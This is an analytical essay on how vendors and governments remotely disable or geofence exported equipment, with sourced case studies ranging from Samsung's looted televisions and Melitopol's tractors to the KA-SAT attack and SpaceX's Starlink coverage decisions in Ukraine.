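# Remote disabling and geofencing of exported equipment for geopolitical ends, and what the record predicts for AI chips

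## What does it mean to disable or geofence exported equipment from afar?

Remote disabling means stopping a machine, or one of its functions, from a distance, either by sending a command or by withholding a permission. A geofence is a rule that makes a device or service work only inside, or only outside, a defined area. Makers of many exported products can do one or both because they stay connected to what they sell to update, repair or bill for it. They have used this power against thieves and at the direction of governments, and some policymakers now want it built into AI chips.

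Samsung's blocking of stolen televisions in South Africa is a simple example of remote disabling. In July 2021 looters took television sets from a Samsung distribution centre at Cato Ridge, in KwaZulu-Natal. On 28 July Samsung (2021) announced that it had activated a block that would disable all the stolen sets' functions, which it hoped would make them harder to sell in South Africa and beyond. The block took effect once the user connected the set to the internet, according to the company release in Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa*. How-To Geek's *Samsung can remotely deactivate your smart TV* explains that Samsung's servers then compared the set's serial number with a list and turned the whole set off if it matched.

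### The steps behind a shutdown

To stop a device from afar, someone has to identify it, learn where it is or who has it, decide what to do, send or withhold a signal, and rely on the device to respond as designed.

Samsung could easily identify the sets because it had an inventory of its own warehouse. For a set stolen from a shop or a home, someone would first have to report the serial number. Samsung also didn't need to know where a set was, since every set on its list was stolen.

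Location matters more when the worry is diversion, the movement of exported goods to a place or user that the seller or the export licence did not allow. Computer-controlled machine tools are a long-standing example, because a tool precise enough for demanding civilian work can also cut parts for a nuclear weapon. *Machine Tools as WMDs*, an editorial by Vernyi in the trade magazine American Machinist, reports that the manufacturer Marubeni Citizen-Cincom put relocation detectors into machines bound for Asian countries in 2001 and into all its new machines from April 2007. After each move, the machine will not restart until the manufacturer issues a new password. The motion sensor detects a move but not the new location, so the manufacturer has to ask where the machine is. The *Export control* page of DMG MORI, another machine-tool maker, describes GPS-based relocation detectors on all its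 machines.

The decision to disable a device can come before or after it stops. Samsung decided to disable its television sets before they stopped working, whereas a relocated machine tool stops automatically and its maker then decides whether to release it. Outsiders most easily overlook the step in which the device carries out the instruction. This step requires a way to recognise a valid instruction, such as a password or a cryptographic signature, and software that the user cannot easily replace. A user can escape the control by defeating any one of the steps, whether by jamming the GPS receiver, pulling out the network cable or fitting a different control unit.

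### Four forms of control

The most direct way to disable equipment remotely is to send it a command to stop. A kill switch is a function the maker built in so that someone other than the owner could stop the device, and Samsung's block is one example. A product without a kill switch may still be open to remote disabling, because ordinary maintenance commands can be misused to stop it.

A geofence or a whitelist applies a standing rule instead of a single command. The relocation lock is a crude geofence, with a tight boundary around the spot where the installer left the machine. A whitelist names the approved devices, and any other device is refused service. Samsung's list instead named the sets to block. If the records are incomplete, a blocklist lets some thieves keep using stolen devices, while a whitelist cuts off lawful users whose devices aren't registered.

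Under a renewable licence, the vendor issues a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of use. The device stops working unless the vendor renews the permission, so the vendor can shut out a customer by not renewing it. Subscription software works roughly like this. Programs in Adobe's Creative Cloud design package contact Adobe's servers when they start, and according to TechPowerUp they usually have a 14-day grace period if they cannot reach the servers.

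Denial of support is slower. The vendor withholds updates, parts, data or repair, and the equipment gradually degrades. The machine-tool maker Spinner, for example, promises to cut off customer service, maintenance and spare parts for a machine as soon as it learns that someone has diverted it in breach of sanctions. This is the only form that does not rely on controls in the device, so it also works on old machines with no network connection. Its effect depends on how soon the machine breaks and whether the user can find parts elsewhere. Spinner concedes that it cannot control the market in used machines, which it estimates at 10,000 worldwide.

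### Fail-open and fail-closed designs

Much of the difference between these forms is whether a device that loses contact with the vendor keeps working (fail-open) or stops (fail-closed).

Samsung's block was fail-open, meaning that a television kept working unless it received a signal to stop. Keeping a stolen set offline was enough to defeat the block, because the set was never checked against the list and could still show broadcast channels. Disconnecting doesn't work against a renewable licence, which is fail-closed, because the device stops when its permission to run isn't renewed. The user would have to forge the permission, tamper with the clock or replace the software, all of which take more skill than unplugging a cable.

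Real products mix the two designs. A machine tool with a relocation lock needs no contact with its maker until someone moves it, and then it fails closed. Creative Cloud fails closed after a delay. A shorter delay lets the vendor act faster but gives paying customers less protection from a server fault. Some equipment, such as a satellite modem, is useless off the network, so its owner cannot hide it from the operator by disconnecting it.

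A fail-closed design also burdens lawful owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* recounts a machinist's complaint that the Mori Seiki milling machine he owned outright shut down whenever it was moved and stayed down until the manufacturer supplied an unlock code. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) reproduces a plate warning that strong vibration alone can trigger the lock. It also asks owners to consult the supplier before a merger, a bankruptcy or an evacuation from a natural disaster.

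### Who holds the control

Four parties may be able to stop a machine: the dealer, the manufacturer, the exporting state (the government with legal power over the vendor) and an intruder.

The dealer is often closest to the customer. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association tells owners who want to move or resell a machine to contact their supplier, and to go to the manufacturer only if they cannot reach the supplier. Some transfers also need individual consent from METI, Japan's trade ministry, so a single move can depend on a dealer, a manufacturer and a government. The manufacturer usually has the technical power because it runs the management system, which is the set of servers, keys and accounts a vendor uses to update, monitor or command devices in the field.

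The exporting state usually leaves that system to the vendor, which receives a legal order and works out what the order requires. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would deactivate all accounts in Venezuela, apart from those on its portfolio site Behance, to comply with a US executive order. Adobe read the order as a ban on almost all transactions and services between American companies and people in Venezuela, according to its statement in PetaPixel (2019). Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the order blocked the Venezuelan government's property and did not cover business with private citizens. Adobe first told customers that the order also prevented refunds, but later changed its reading and promised refunds to those who had bought directly. A vendor that faces penalties only for doing too little has good reason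 to cut off more people than the state asked.

An intruder can take the place of all three. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker disabled modems that used KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker entered the trusted management segment of the network through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a gateway for remote access. The attacker then moved to the part that operated the modems and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of them at once, overwriting key data in their memory. Most of the affected modems across Europe went offline within about 45 minutes, and the attack disabled a majority of the active modems in Ukraine. A factory reset could restore them, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was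 often quicker.

Two details of the KA-SAT attack matter for other equipment. Viasat owned the satellite, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the previous operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground network on its behalf. The damage also spread beyond Ukraine to tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe. Aerospace America cites a Johns Hopkins paper that found that the attack cut off remote command of a fifth of the wind turbines Enercon operated in Germany.

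### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) offer the best-known explanation of how a government turns a private company's position into leverage over other countries. Newcomers to an economic network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, and many services grow more useful as more people join, so a few hubs end up with most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect") and to cut others off or penalise their use of the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

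Besides authority over the hub, a state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman use this second condition to explain why the same government can do more in one network than in another. By 2016, SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carried more than 6.5 billion payment messages a year among some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies could demand its data and shut countries out, as long as they agreed. On the internet, Washington could require American companies to hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut other states off.

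Such limits can change quickly. In the interview *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman 2026), Farrell recalls that the US Treasury once helped SWIFT fend off American requests for data, but reversed its position after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A vendor's management system is a hub in this sense, and it gives more control than SWIFT does, because every device in the field depends on it and usually nobody else can issue a valid update or unlock code. Farrell and Newman's WIRED article *The Enshittification of American Power* extends the argument to equipment: buyers of the F-35 fighter also depend on its communications, parts and technical support, and users of the satellite network Starlink depend on a single American company.

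Several predictions follow for vendors under a state's jurisdiction. If the law lets the state demand data but not order a shutdown, the state will get telemetry (the data a device reports about its condition, use or location) and little more. If the law allows both, the state can have both, whatever the vendor promised its customers. If authority over the vendor is split between countries, their governments will have to agree, or one will have to pressure another. ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, is in that last position. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) describes how American pressure on Europe keeps ASML from selling those machines to China.

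Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose older work on interdependence Farrell and Newman set out to revise, were more optimistic. They held that global networks blunt coercion by making countries depend on each other, and that lopsided positions even out as rivals fill the gaps. This objection has some force for equipment, because a farmer or a telecom operator can buy the next machine from someone else, while a bank has hardly any alternative to SWIFT. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude ordinary commodities that have many suppliers and don't need a shared network. A vendor's government should therefore have the most leverage from machines that buyers have already installed and cannot soon replace, and less from future sales.

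The two accounts have grown closer over time. In the interview with Krugman, Farrell says that the more a power uses its chokepoints, the more others will defend themselves or retaliate. He now describes a security dilemma, in which each country's effort to protect itself makes the others feel less safe.

### How good the evidence is

Claims about remote disabling range from signed company statements to rumour. Four grades keep them apart.

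| Grade | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted by the party that acted | A vendor, dealer or government says that it used the control | Its motives, and whatever it chose to leave out |
| Reported by sources | Officials, investigators or journalists describe a use that the acting party has not confirmed | The sources' access and interests |
| Shown technically but never used | Engineers or documents establish that the control exists, with no known use | Whether anyone would use it, and how well it would work |
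| Alleged or denied | Someone claims a use or a hidden function without proof, or the accused party rejects the claim | Whether it is true at all |

Samsung's block belongs in the top grade. Different points within a single case can also fall into different grades. Viasat described how the attacker disabled its modems, but the attacker has not admitted to the attack, and the attribution to Russia rests on British, EU and American statements cited in BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

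Careful grading cannot correct for cases that never become public. Televisions disabled after a riot make news, as did the tractors that Russian troops looted from Melitopol in Ukraine. But a manufacturer's quiet refusal to issue an unlock code goes unreported, and a buyer who obtained the machine illegally is unlikely to complain in public. Tom's Guide's *Samsung using little-known ‘kill switch’ to brick stolen TVs* notes that Samsung spoke publicly about the function only after using it on the looted sets. Vernyi suspected that other toolmakers had relocation locks they had not publicised.

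Failures are also hard to see. DMG MORI (2024) said that it was fitting more relocation devices but could not rule out that third parties had delivered its machines to Russia. It did not say how many locks had held or failed. The hardest cases to find are those in which a vendor or government could have stopped a device and chose not to, and those in which a threat worked so well that nobody had to carry it out. The public record can therefore show that a control works and what followed when someone used it, but it can't provide a rate of use or success, because nobody outside the vendors and governments knows how many times they considered using one.

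## Can a vendor stop looted or diverted machines from working?

The best-known wartime case of remote disabling concerns farm machinery that Russian troops stole in Melitopol, a city in south-eastern Ukraine that they had occupied since early March 2022. Named witnesses say the machines were stolen and tracked. The evidence that they were remotely locked is weaker, and nobody has publicly claimed to have sent the command.

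### The Melitopol tractors

The machines belonged to Agrotek, a Ukrainian John Deere dealer with eight stores. The fullest account is *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister, which CNN published on 1 May 2022. Their contact in Melitopol, unnamed for safety reasons, said the troops first seized two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. Over the following weeks they took everything else, 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. The combines cost $300,000 each. Rival groups of soldiers looted the dealership, some in the morning and others in the evening, and a camera recorded a flatbed truck with the white "Z" of the Russian invasion force.

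Some of the machines went no further than a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The contact said the thieves could not turn the harvesters on there because someone had locked them remotely.

Other sources support parts of this account. On 5 April Melitopol's mayor, Ivan Fedorov, wrote on Facebook that the occupiers had looted goods worth more than €1.5 million from two machinery dealers, and that GPS showed the equipment in Crimea and Chechnya (Ukrainska Pravda, *Property of Melitopol shops looted by invaders found in Crimea and Chechnya*, 2022). His figure is well below CNN's, but he gave it while the looting was still going on. The dealer also posted about the thefts several times. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad said in comments on those posts that the machines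 had been remotely locked.

Väderstad is the only named source for the lock, but it makes seeders and tillage equipment, so its comment may not cover the Deere harvesters. The evidence that those were locked comes from one anonymous contact. The lock therefore belongs in the second grade of evidence, "reported by sources", while the theft and the tracking are supported by public statements from the mayor and the dealer.

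### How a dealer can track and lock a tractor

Deere connects its machines through its JDLink service. John Deere's *ISG Telematic Subscription (JDLink™)* (2018), the contract for Europe, Ukraine and Russia, describes a terminal on the machine that sends data to Deere's servers, usually through a SIM card. The owner can view the data on a website and set a geofence that triggers a text message when the machine crosses it. All Deere dealers can read a machine's diagnostic data unless the customer restricts them. Dealers can also service the machine and update its software remotely with the Service ADVISOR Remote program.

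This explains how Agrotek could follow its stock to Chechnya. It also suggests how the machines could have been locked, since someone who can change a machine's software may be able to stop it from starting. But the contracts do not establish that Deere had built a kill switch. John Deere's *JDLink™ Subscription Terms & Conditions* (2020) allow the company to cut off the data service to a stolen machine, or to one in an embargoed country. That would not stop the engine, and it would prevent anyone using the service from tracking the machine.

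Published explanations of the lock differ, and nobody who took part has described the mechanism. DW writes that someone remotely activated anti-theft devices on the machines. Deere dealers do sell such equipment. The trade magazine Farm Contractor & Large Scale Farmer lists individually coded keys and immobilisers alongside JDLink's geofencing. The trade-press article *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) instead points to VIN-locking, which requires an authorised technician to enter a code before working on a machine's internal network. VIN-locking could stop a thief from simply fitting a new control unit, but it does not explain why a working harvester would no longer start.

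### Who sent the lock

Most accounts of the lock draw on the CNN report but disagree about who locked the harvesters. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealership, Entrepreneur credits the manufacturer, and Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credits the owners. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors* first credits "unidentified Ukrainians" and later the dealership. CNN's contact had said only that the harvesters "were locked remotely". The Drive (2022) noted that the reports named no one responsible. It sent questions to Deere, which had not replied by publication.

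The dealer, Agrotek, is the most likely to have locked the machines. It had lost them to theft, could see where they were and had the ordinary service tools. Those tools run through Deere's management system, so Deere could probably have blocked a lock it opposed, and it may have helped with this one. None of the reports mentions a government order, and a dealer hardly needs one to lock its own stolen stock. Melitopol is therefore a weak precedent for disabling equipment that a foreign customer has bought.

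How quickly the lock took effect is also unknown. The mayor knew by 5 April that machines had reached Chechnya, and CNN reported the lock on 1 May, but neither said when the command was sent. It could have taken effect within minutes or only when a harvester next picked up a mobile signal. None of the reports describes a lawful user whose machine stopped as a side effect.

### What happened to the machines

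When CNN reported the story, the machines were at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The contact had heard that the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and said the thieves would make some money even if they sold the harvesters for parts.

The consultants could have used cracked copies of Deere's software, which American farmers had for years been buying from Ukraine because only authorised technicians could complete some repairs. The writer and activist Doctorow (2022) predicted that if the thieves unlocked the machines, they would probably use Ukrainian software. Whether they succeeded is not publicly known. The evidence supports only a delay of some weeks in 2022, which may or may not have included the harvest.

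Russians seem to have put other looted machines straight to use. Ukraine's National Resistance Center, an official body that supports resistance in occupied areas, says that Russians took 216 farm machines from captured farms in the Donetsk region to Krasnodar, in southern Russia, and that an agricultural company owned by a former Russian agriculture minister now operates them. This is a wartime claim by one side, and it doesn't establish whether the machines had locks or whether anyone tried to activate them. If it is accurate, the Melitopol thieves could have expected a large farm business to be ready to use their stolen machinery if it had not been locked.

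### Could the same lock stop any farmer?

Doctorow thought that the many readers who enjoyed the Melitopol story should find it alarming, because anyone who can "pressure, hack, or convince" Deere can disable any Deere tractor anywhere. His original column on Pluralistic added anyone who blackmails a single authorised technician. Russia's military hackers, who have a record of attacking Ukrainian infrastructure, could use the same function against Ukrainian farms. Doctorow also argued that Deere designed the locks to control American farmers' repairs and charge for them, and that their use against looters was incidental.

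John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, gave the opposing view in *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors*. He saw a benefit in systems that help owners find and recover stolen vehicles. He also doubted that hackers could do much damage to a country's farming, arguing that they would first have to break into a large manufacturer and then attack farm by farm.

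Doctorow and Fulton disagree more about scale than about theft. Doctorow accepts that locks make stolen goods somewhat less valuable, and Fulton accepts that an attacker would get in through the manufacturer. Fulton's farm-by-farm argument looks weak, because the KA-SAT attacker reached modems across Europe through a single management system. But Doctorow's "any tractor, anywhere" goes too far, since an old tractor without a terminal cannot receive a command. The risk grows as farmers replace old machines with connected ones, and it falls on lawful owners, who vastly outnumber thieves.

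A columnist in Precision Farming Dealer (2022) also worried about political use, warning that Western manufacturers could turn connected cars, tractors and aircraft throughout Russia into "useless lumps of steel". According to its own statement on Russia, John Deere took slower measures. It suspended shipments, let its dealers' contracts lapse in November 2022 and sold its Russian finance business the following year. Those steps amount to a partial denial of support, since machines already in the fields keep running until they need something that only Deere can supply.

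### Kadyrov's Cybertruck

Ramzan Kadyrov, who rules Chechnya, made the most publicised claim of this kind about a car. In August 2024 he showed off a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pick-up, with a machine gun mounted on the roof, and said it was a gift from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. On 19 September he complained that Musk had disabled it remotely and that Kadyrov's men had had to tow it (Hogg, 2024, *Chechen leader accuses Elon Musk of remotely disabling his machine gun-wielding Cybertruck*). Musk had already called the gift story a lie.

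Little evidence supports Kadyrov's claim that Musk disconnected his Cybertruck, and an ordinary breakdown fits the facts equally well. Kadyrov said the truck had fought in Ukraine, but according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Chechen leader Kadyrov complains that Musk disconnected his Tesla Cybertruck* (2024), nobody had confirmed that any Cybertruck had been used there. He soon posted a video of several more armed Cybertrucks driving through woods, and said that the shutdown had not affected two others. If Tesla had wanted to keep its trucks out of his hands, it would have had the same reason to disable those too.

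Tesla's press service had not commented on Kadyrov's claim when Bloomberg published *Chechen Leader Kadyrov Says Musk Remotely Disabled Cybertruck* (2024). Tesla came closest to a denial eleven months later, when it responded to a rapper's video of a Cybertruck that it had supposedly shut down on a motorway. Tesla called the video fake and added that it "does NOT disable vehicles remotely" (Malashenko, 2025, *Fact Check*).

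That statement describes what Tesla does and leaves open what it could do. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Uses Cybertruck Explosion to Show Tesla Can Remotely Unlock* reports that Musk's response to a Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 showed that Tesla can unlock and monitor its vehicles remotely. This doesn't establish that Tesla can stop them. The cybersecurity journalist Mikael Thalen told InsideEVs, in *‘I’m In The Middle Of Traffic, Bro’*, that nobody had ever formally confirmed that Tesla can remotely disable a vehicle. Kadyrov's story belongs in the lowest grade, alleged or denied.

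### Machine tools and turbines

Farm machinery and cars have limited military use. Machine tools matter far more to an arms industry, and their makers have had relocation locks for two decades. Yet Russian weapons plants use many imported machine tools. No published figures show how many more they would have without the locks.

The lock's design explains some of the gap. It reacts to movement, so a machine that a Russian plant bought lawfully and left in place will never trigger it, whatever the plant makes. If the lock has no GPS, a front company can give a false address when it asks for the unlock code. Many older machines on the used market have no movement detector. The evidence that the locks exist is in the top grade because manufacturers openly describe them, but their effect on Russian arms production has not been measured.

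A vendor with no remote lock can still sue and withhold further deliveries, as Siemens did when its gas turbines were diverted. The German engineering company had sold four turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned company, for a power station at Taman in southern Russia. In July 2017 Siemens said that all four had ended up in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014 and where EU sanctions barred such equipment. The move broke the sales contract. Siemens offered to buy the turbines back, sued in Moscow and halted deliveries of power-station equipment to state-controlled customers in Russia. The EU added people and companies involved in the transfer to its sanctions list.

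None of this stopped the turbines from starting. The Russian courts rejected Siemens's claims, and the two Crimean power stations began generating in October 2018, about 15 months after the company made the diversion public. Siemens announced no remote shutdown, so the case is evidence about contracts, lawsuits and denial of support, not remote locks, and it involved a state that badly wanted the electricity and had its own turbine engineers. Refusing to service the machines may still raise the cost of running them, since large turbines need regular inspections and specialised parts.

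### The Porsches that would not start

In late November 2025, Porsche owners in Russia began reporting that their cars would not start or had stalled. Rolf, a large Russian dealer group, traced the fault to the Vehicle Tracking System, a satellite-linked alarm that can immobilise a car if it detects a theft. The alarm units had lost their connection. Mechanics got some cars running again by resetting or removing the unit.

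Porsche had stopped supplying Russia in 2022, so it was easy to suspect a deliberate shutdown, and Rolf raised the possibility without offering proof. A lost connection would look the same to a driver whether Porsche had cut the service, a contract with a network operator had lapsed, or Russian jamming had blocked the signal. The breakdowns are in the second grade of evidence, and the claim that somebody ordered them is in the lowest.

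Whatever the cause, the cars behaved as though they were fail-closed. The people stranded were ordinary owners, many of whom had bought their cars lawfully before the war. The fix was quick because the alarm was a separate unit that a mechanic could reach.

### When a lock works

These cases suggest that a lock stops a stolen device from working when the vendor learns of the theft early, the device can still receive a signal or needs regular permission to run, and the thief has no specialist who can bypass the lock. Samsung's looted televisions met most of those conditions, at least for households that wanted to go online. A smuggled Starlink terminal meets the second condition because it cannot work without the operator's network. Tractors and many smuggled AI chips can work offline, so the lock has to be in place before the thief disconnects them.

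The timing of a lockout matters as much as whether it is permanent. A harvester locked through August loses a year's work even if someone unlocks it in October. Two idle months matter much less for a machine tool, which may work for decades.

More often, the lock reduces what the thief can earn. A buyer will pay less for a harvester that needs a consultant to unlock it, and even less for one that is only good for parts. That may be enough to deter a gang that steals for resale. It deters soldiers less, because they paid nothing for the machines and had military trucks to carry them. Parts keep their value only if they work in other machines, so pairing each part with its original machine strengthens the deterrent but makes legitimate repairs harder.

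Locks fail when the vendor does not know where the machine is, when the machine never does what triggers the lock, or when the new owner has the time and engineers to remove it. A state has more time and engineers than a looter. A bypass developed for one harvester should also work on every harvester with the same software, so a lock that seriously hinders someone with one stolen machine may be a minor expense for a government that diverts hundreds.

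## Who decided where Starlink worked in Ukraine from 2022 to 2025?

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk controls. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's invasion and the KA-SAT attack, Ukrainian deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked Musk on Twitter for terminals. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was on, according to Reuters (2025). By the middle of 2023, Ukraine's army, hospitals, businesses and aid groups were using more than 42,000 terminals, according to a New York Times investigation carried by Deccan Herald. Musk and his company decided where almost all of them worked, and Ukraine could only make requests. The US government bought control over a few hundred terminals in June 2023.

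### Limits by area, terminal and speed

SpaceX can restrict service by area because it chooses where its satellites point their beams. Each satellite sends several beams to the ground at once, and a proprietary procedure assigns each beam to a cell about 20 km across, according to *Toward Pseudorange-Based PNT with Starlink* (2026). SpaceX's staff see these cells as hexagons on an internal coverage map. The company can probably set boundaries more precisely than the cells allow, since every terminal has a satellite-navigation receiver and SpaceX knows each terminal's location and movement. The New York Times reported that SpaceX used this location data to enforce its geofence along the Ukrainian front.

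SpaceX can cut off a single terminal by stopping service to its account. Zhao, Baude and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* that a terminal without a subscription still connects to the satellites but reaches little besides Starlink's website and billing system. Late in 2022, about 1,300 terminals from a British supplier stopped working in Ukraine because the government could not pay the monthly fee of $2,500 per terminal, or $3.25 million in total.

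Starlink's speed limits depend on the customer's plan. In November 2025 SpaceX lowered the limit on its ordinary mobile plans from 550 to 450 mph and suggested that faster customers buy an aviation plan (AIN, 2025). Four months later it cut the limit to 100 mph after detecting some customers travelling faster, according to iPad Pilot News' *Starlink Update* (2026). A limit that low affects light aircraft but not cars or most boats. SpaceX made both changes for commercial reasons and simply notified its customers.

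Unlike a tractor, a Starlink terminal is useless offline. Zhao and colleagues describe how a terminal switches satellites every 15 seconds, at the same moments around the world, and relies on a central controller for their locations. The service is therefore fail-closed, meaning it stops if the controller's instructions stop, and a thief would need their own satellites to get around that. In July 2025, an internal software fault took Starlink down worldwide. A Ukrainian commander wrote that it was down along the entire front, and reported two and a half hours later that it was back.

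The operator can locate a terminal more easily than it can tell which army is using it, and a cell 20 km across can contain both armies. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s sea drones run on smuggled Starlink* reports that SpaceX used a whitelist when it blocked Russian access at Kyiv's request in February 2026. Until then, SpaceX had relied mainly on geofencing.

*Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) provides some outside evidence of that boundary. It located 3,722 of the Wi-Fi routers supplied with Starlink terminals in Ukraine, and the resulting map traced the front line in the Donbas. The paper took this as broad confirmation that Starlink did not work on occupied land. The map is weaker evidence of a geofence than it appears, because most of the terminals belonged to Ukrainians, who would have been on their own side of the front anyway.

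### The refusal over Crimea

On the night of 16 September 2022, Ukraine sent drone boats packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, and lost contact with them on the way. A year later, Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and that the drones then washed ashore.

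Isaacson withdrew that account within a few days, according to Darcy in *An explosive Elon Musk biography is just hitting shelves*. Musk had replied that Starlink had never been active over Crimea. He said he had received an emergency request to switch it on as far as Sevastopol and had refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then wrote that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had only reaffirmed an existing policy on the night of the attack.

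The correction does not fully settle what happened. Isaacson's source for the earlier policy was Musk, who was also his source for the original story. The Washington Post, which had published an extract, corrected it to say that Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began. That wording implies that the service had once worked there, but Musk says it never did.

Ukrainians who took part in the attack still say that Musk switched Starlink off. *First surface vessel attack on Crimea failed as Musk turned off connection* (Mazurenko, 2024) includes one participant's recollection that the boats were 70 km from the frigate Admiral Makarov when they lost the connection. Five boats had got that far, each carrying 108 kg of TNT, and only two returned to base. The crew's experience is compatible with Musk's version, since a boat that crosses a coverage boundary loses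 its signal just as abruptly as one whose service is switched off. A strict 100 km limit should have stopped the boats some 30 km earlier, but neither figure is precise enough to support a conclusion.

Refusing to extend coverage is easier to defend than shutting it off, even though the effect on a drone boat is the same. A shutdown takes away a service that soldiers are relying on at that moment and gives them no chance to prepare, whereas a refusal leaves the customer with the service it already had. None of these accounts suggests that SpaceX had promised Ukraine coverage at Sevastopol. But the refusal would be easier to defend if SpaceX had told the Ukrainians where coverage ended. Once they knew, they modified the boats, and they hit Russian targets at Sevastopol in October.

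Musk gave two different reasons. At the time, he cited the risk of escalation. *‘How am I in this war?’*, by Lyngaas, reports that Musk feared an attack on the fleet would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, and that he discussed the danger with the US national security adviser, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and the Russian ambassador. When Fedorov pleaded for the connection, Musk told him that Ukraine was "going too far".

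The other reason, sanctions, came a year later, when Musk told a conference in September 2023 that SpaceX could not turn on service in Crimea without explicit government approval (Kyiv Independent's *Musk says he didn't turn on Starlink near Crimea*). American law partly supports this. *General License No. 8*, issued by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, permits telecommunications traffic involving Crimea but does not authorise anyone to sell satellite capacity there. SpaceX could have asked for an exception, but none of these accounts describes it doing so. Mazurenko's sources say that when Ukrainians appealed to Washington, the Americans replied that SpaceX was a private company and they couldn't put pressure on it. If sanctions had been the obstacle, those officials would have been the right people to remove it.

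Musk therefore decided alone. He had no military contract to break, because SpaceX was still donating terminals (Copp, 2023, *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*). Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, blamed Musk for civilian deaths, arguing in posts quoted by Fortune (2023) that the ships he had spared went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

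### The order over Kherson and Donetsk

About two weeks after the failed raid, while Ukraine was retaking territory in the south and east, Musk ordered SpaceX to switch off coverage that was already working, Reuters reported. Three people familiar with the order said he told Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices, to cut service in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk province. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of the three. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the cells went dark on their map.

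Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another, surveillance drones went dark, and artillery units that used Starlink to help them aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the blackout was why troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, east of Kherson. The official said the encirclement had "stalled entirely". Ukraine later took both Beryslav and Kherson, so the lasting military effect was a delay of unknown length and any casualties that resulted.

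The evidence for an outage is stronger than the evidence for the order. Taras Tymochko, a military signals specialist, and Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert, were both in the south at the time. Tymochko remembered an interruption of several hours, and Tsirkun one of several days. Neither could know the cause. Everything about Musk's instruction comes from the three anonymous sources. One dated it to 30 September 2022, and the others only to around then. Reuters could not establish what prompted it, how large an area it covered or how long it lasted.

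SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong, and Musk and Nicolls did not respond. In March 2025, before the investigation appeared, Musk had written about cutting Ukraine off, "we would never do such a thing". The order falls in the second grade of evidence, "reported by sources".

A 2023 New York Times report offers a more innocent explanation for lost connections that autumn: SpaceX's geofence followed the front line, so Ukrainian units advancing on Kherson outran their coverage. Fedorov and officers would then message Musk and SpaceX employees to ask for service in the newly recaptured areas, and Fedorov said the company responded "very promptly". This would fit Tsirkun's recollection that there was no connection "when we started to proceed". But Reuters' three sources said that before Musk's order, Starlink had worked right up to Ukraine's pre-invasion border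 with Russia. If they are right, the order created the boundary the Times described, and the troops then spent weeks asking SpaceX to move it.

The sources believed that Musk had again acted out of fear of nuclear retaliation. On 21 September Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if Russia's "territorial integrity" were at risk. Musk had been talking privately for weeks with Biden administration officials, some of whom shared his fear. Reuters does not report that any of them asked for a shutdown. Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon in a panic got few explanations.

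Sanctions could have justified only part of the order. OFAC's *General License No. 19* (2022) withheld permission to sell satellite capacity in the "so-called" Donetsk and Luhansk people's republics, the regions that Russia had recognised as states just before the invasion. It did not name Kherson, where the order did the most reported damage.

### The limits on drones

SpaceX announced its next restriction publicly. On 8 February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that the Ukrainians had used it in ways that were "not part of any agreement" (C4ISRNET, 2023). She told reporters that SpaceX could limit such use and had already done so, but did not say how.

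According to SpaceNews, SpaceX meant Starlink for humanitarian purposes and accepted that soldiers would use it to communicate, but objected to their using it to control attack drones. Shotwell cited the standard commercial agreement that every Starlink user signs, which restricts offensive use, but conceded that the company had not thought much about how Ukraine might use the service. The decision to limit drone control is the only one from this period that SpaceX both admitted and tied to a written rule.

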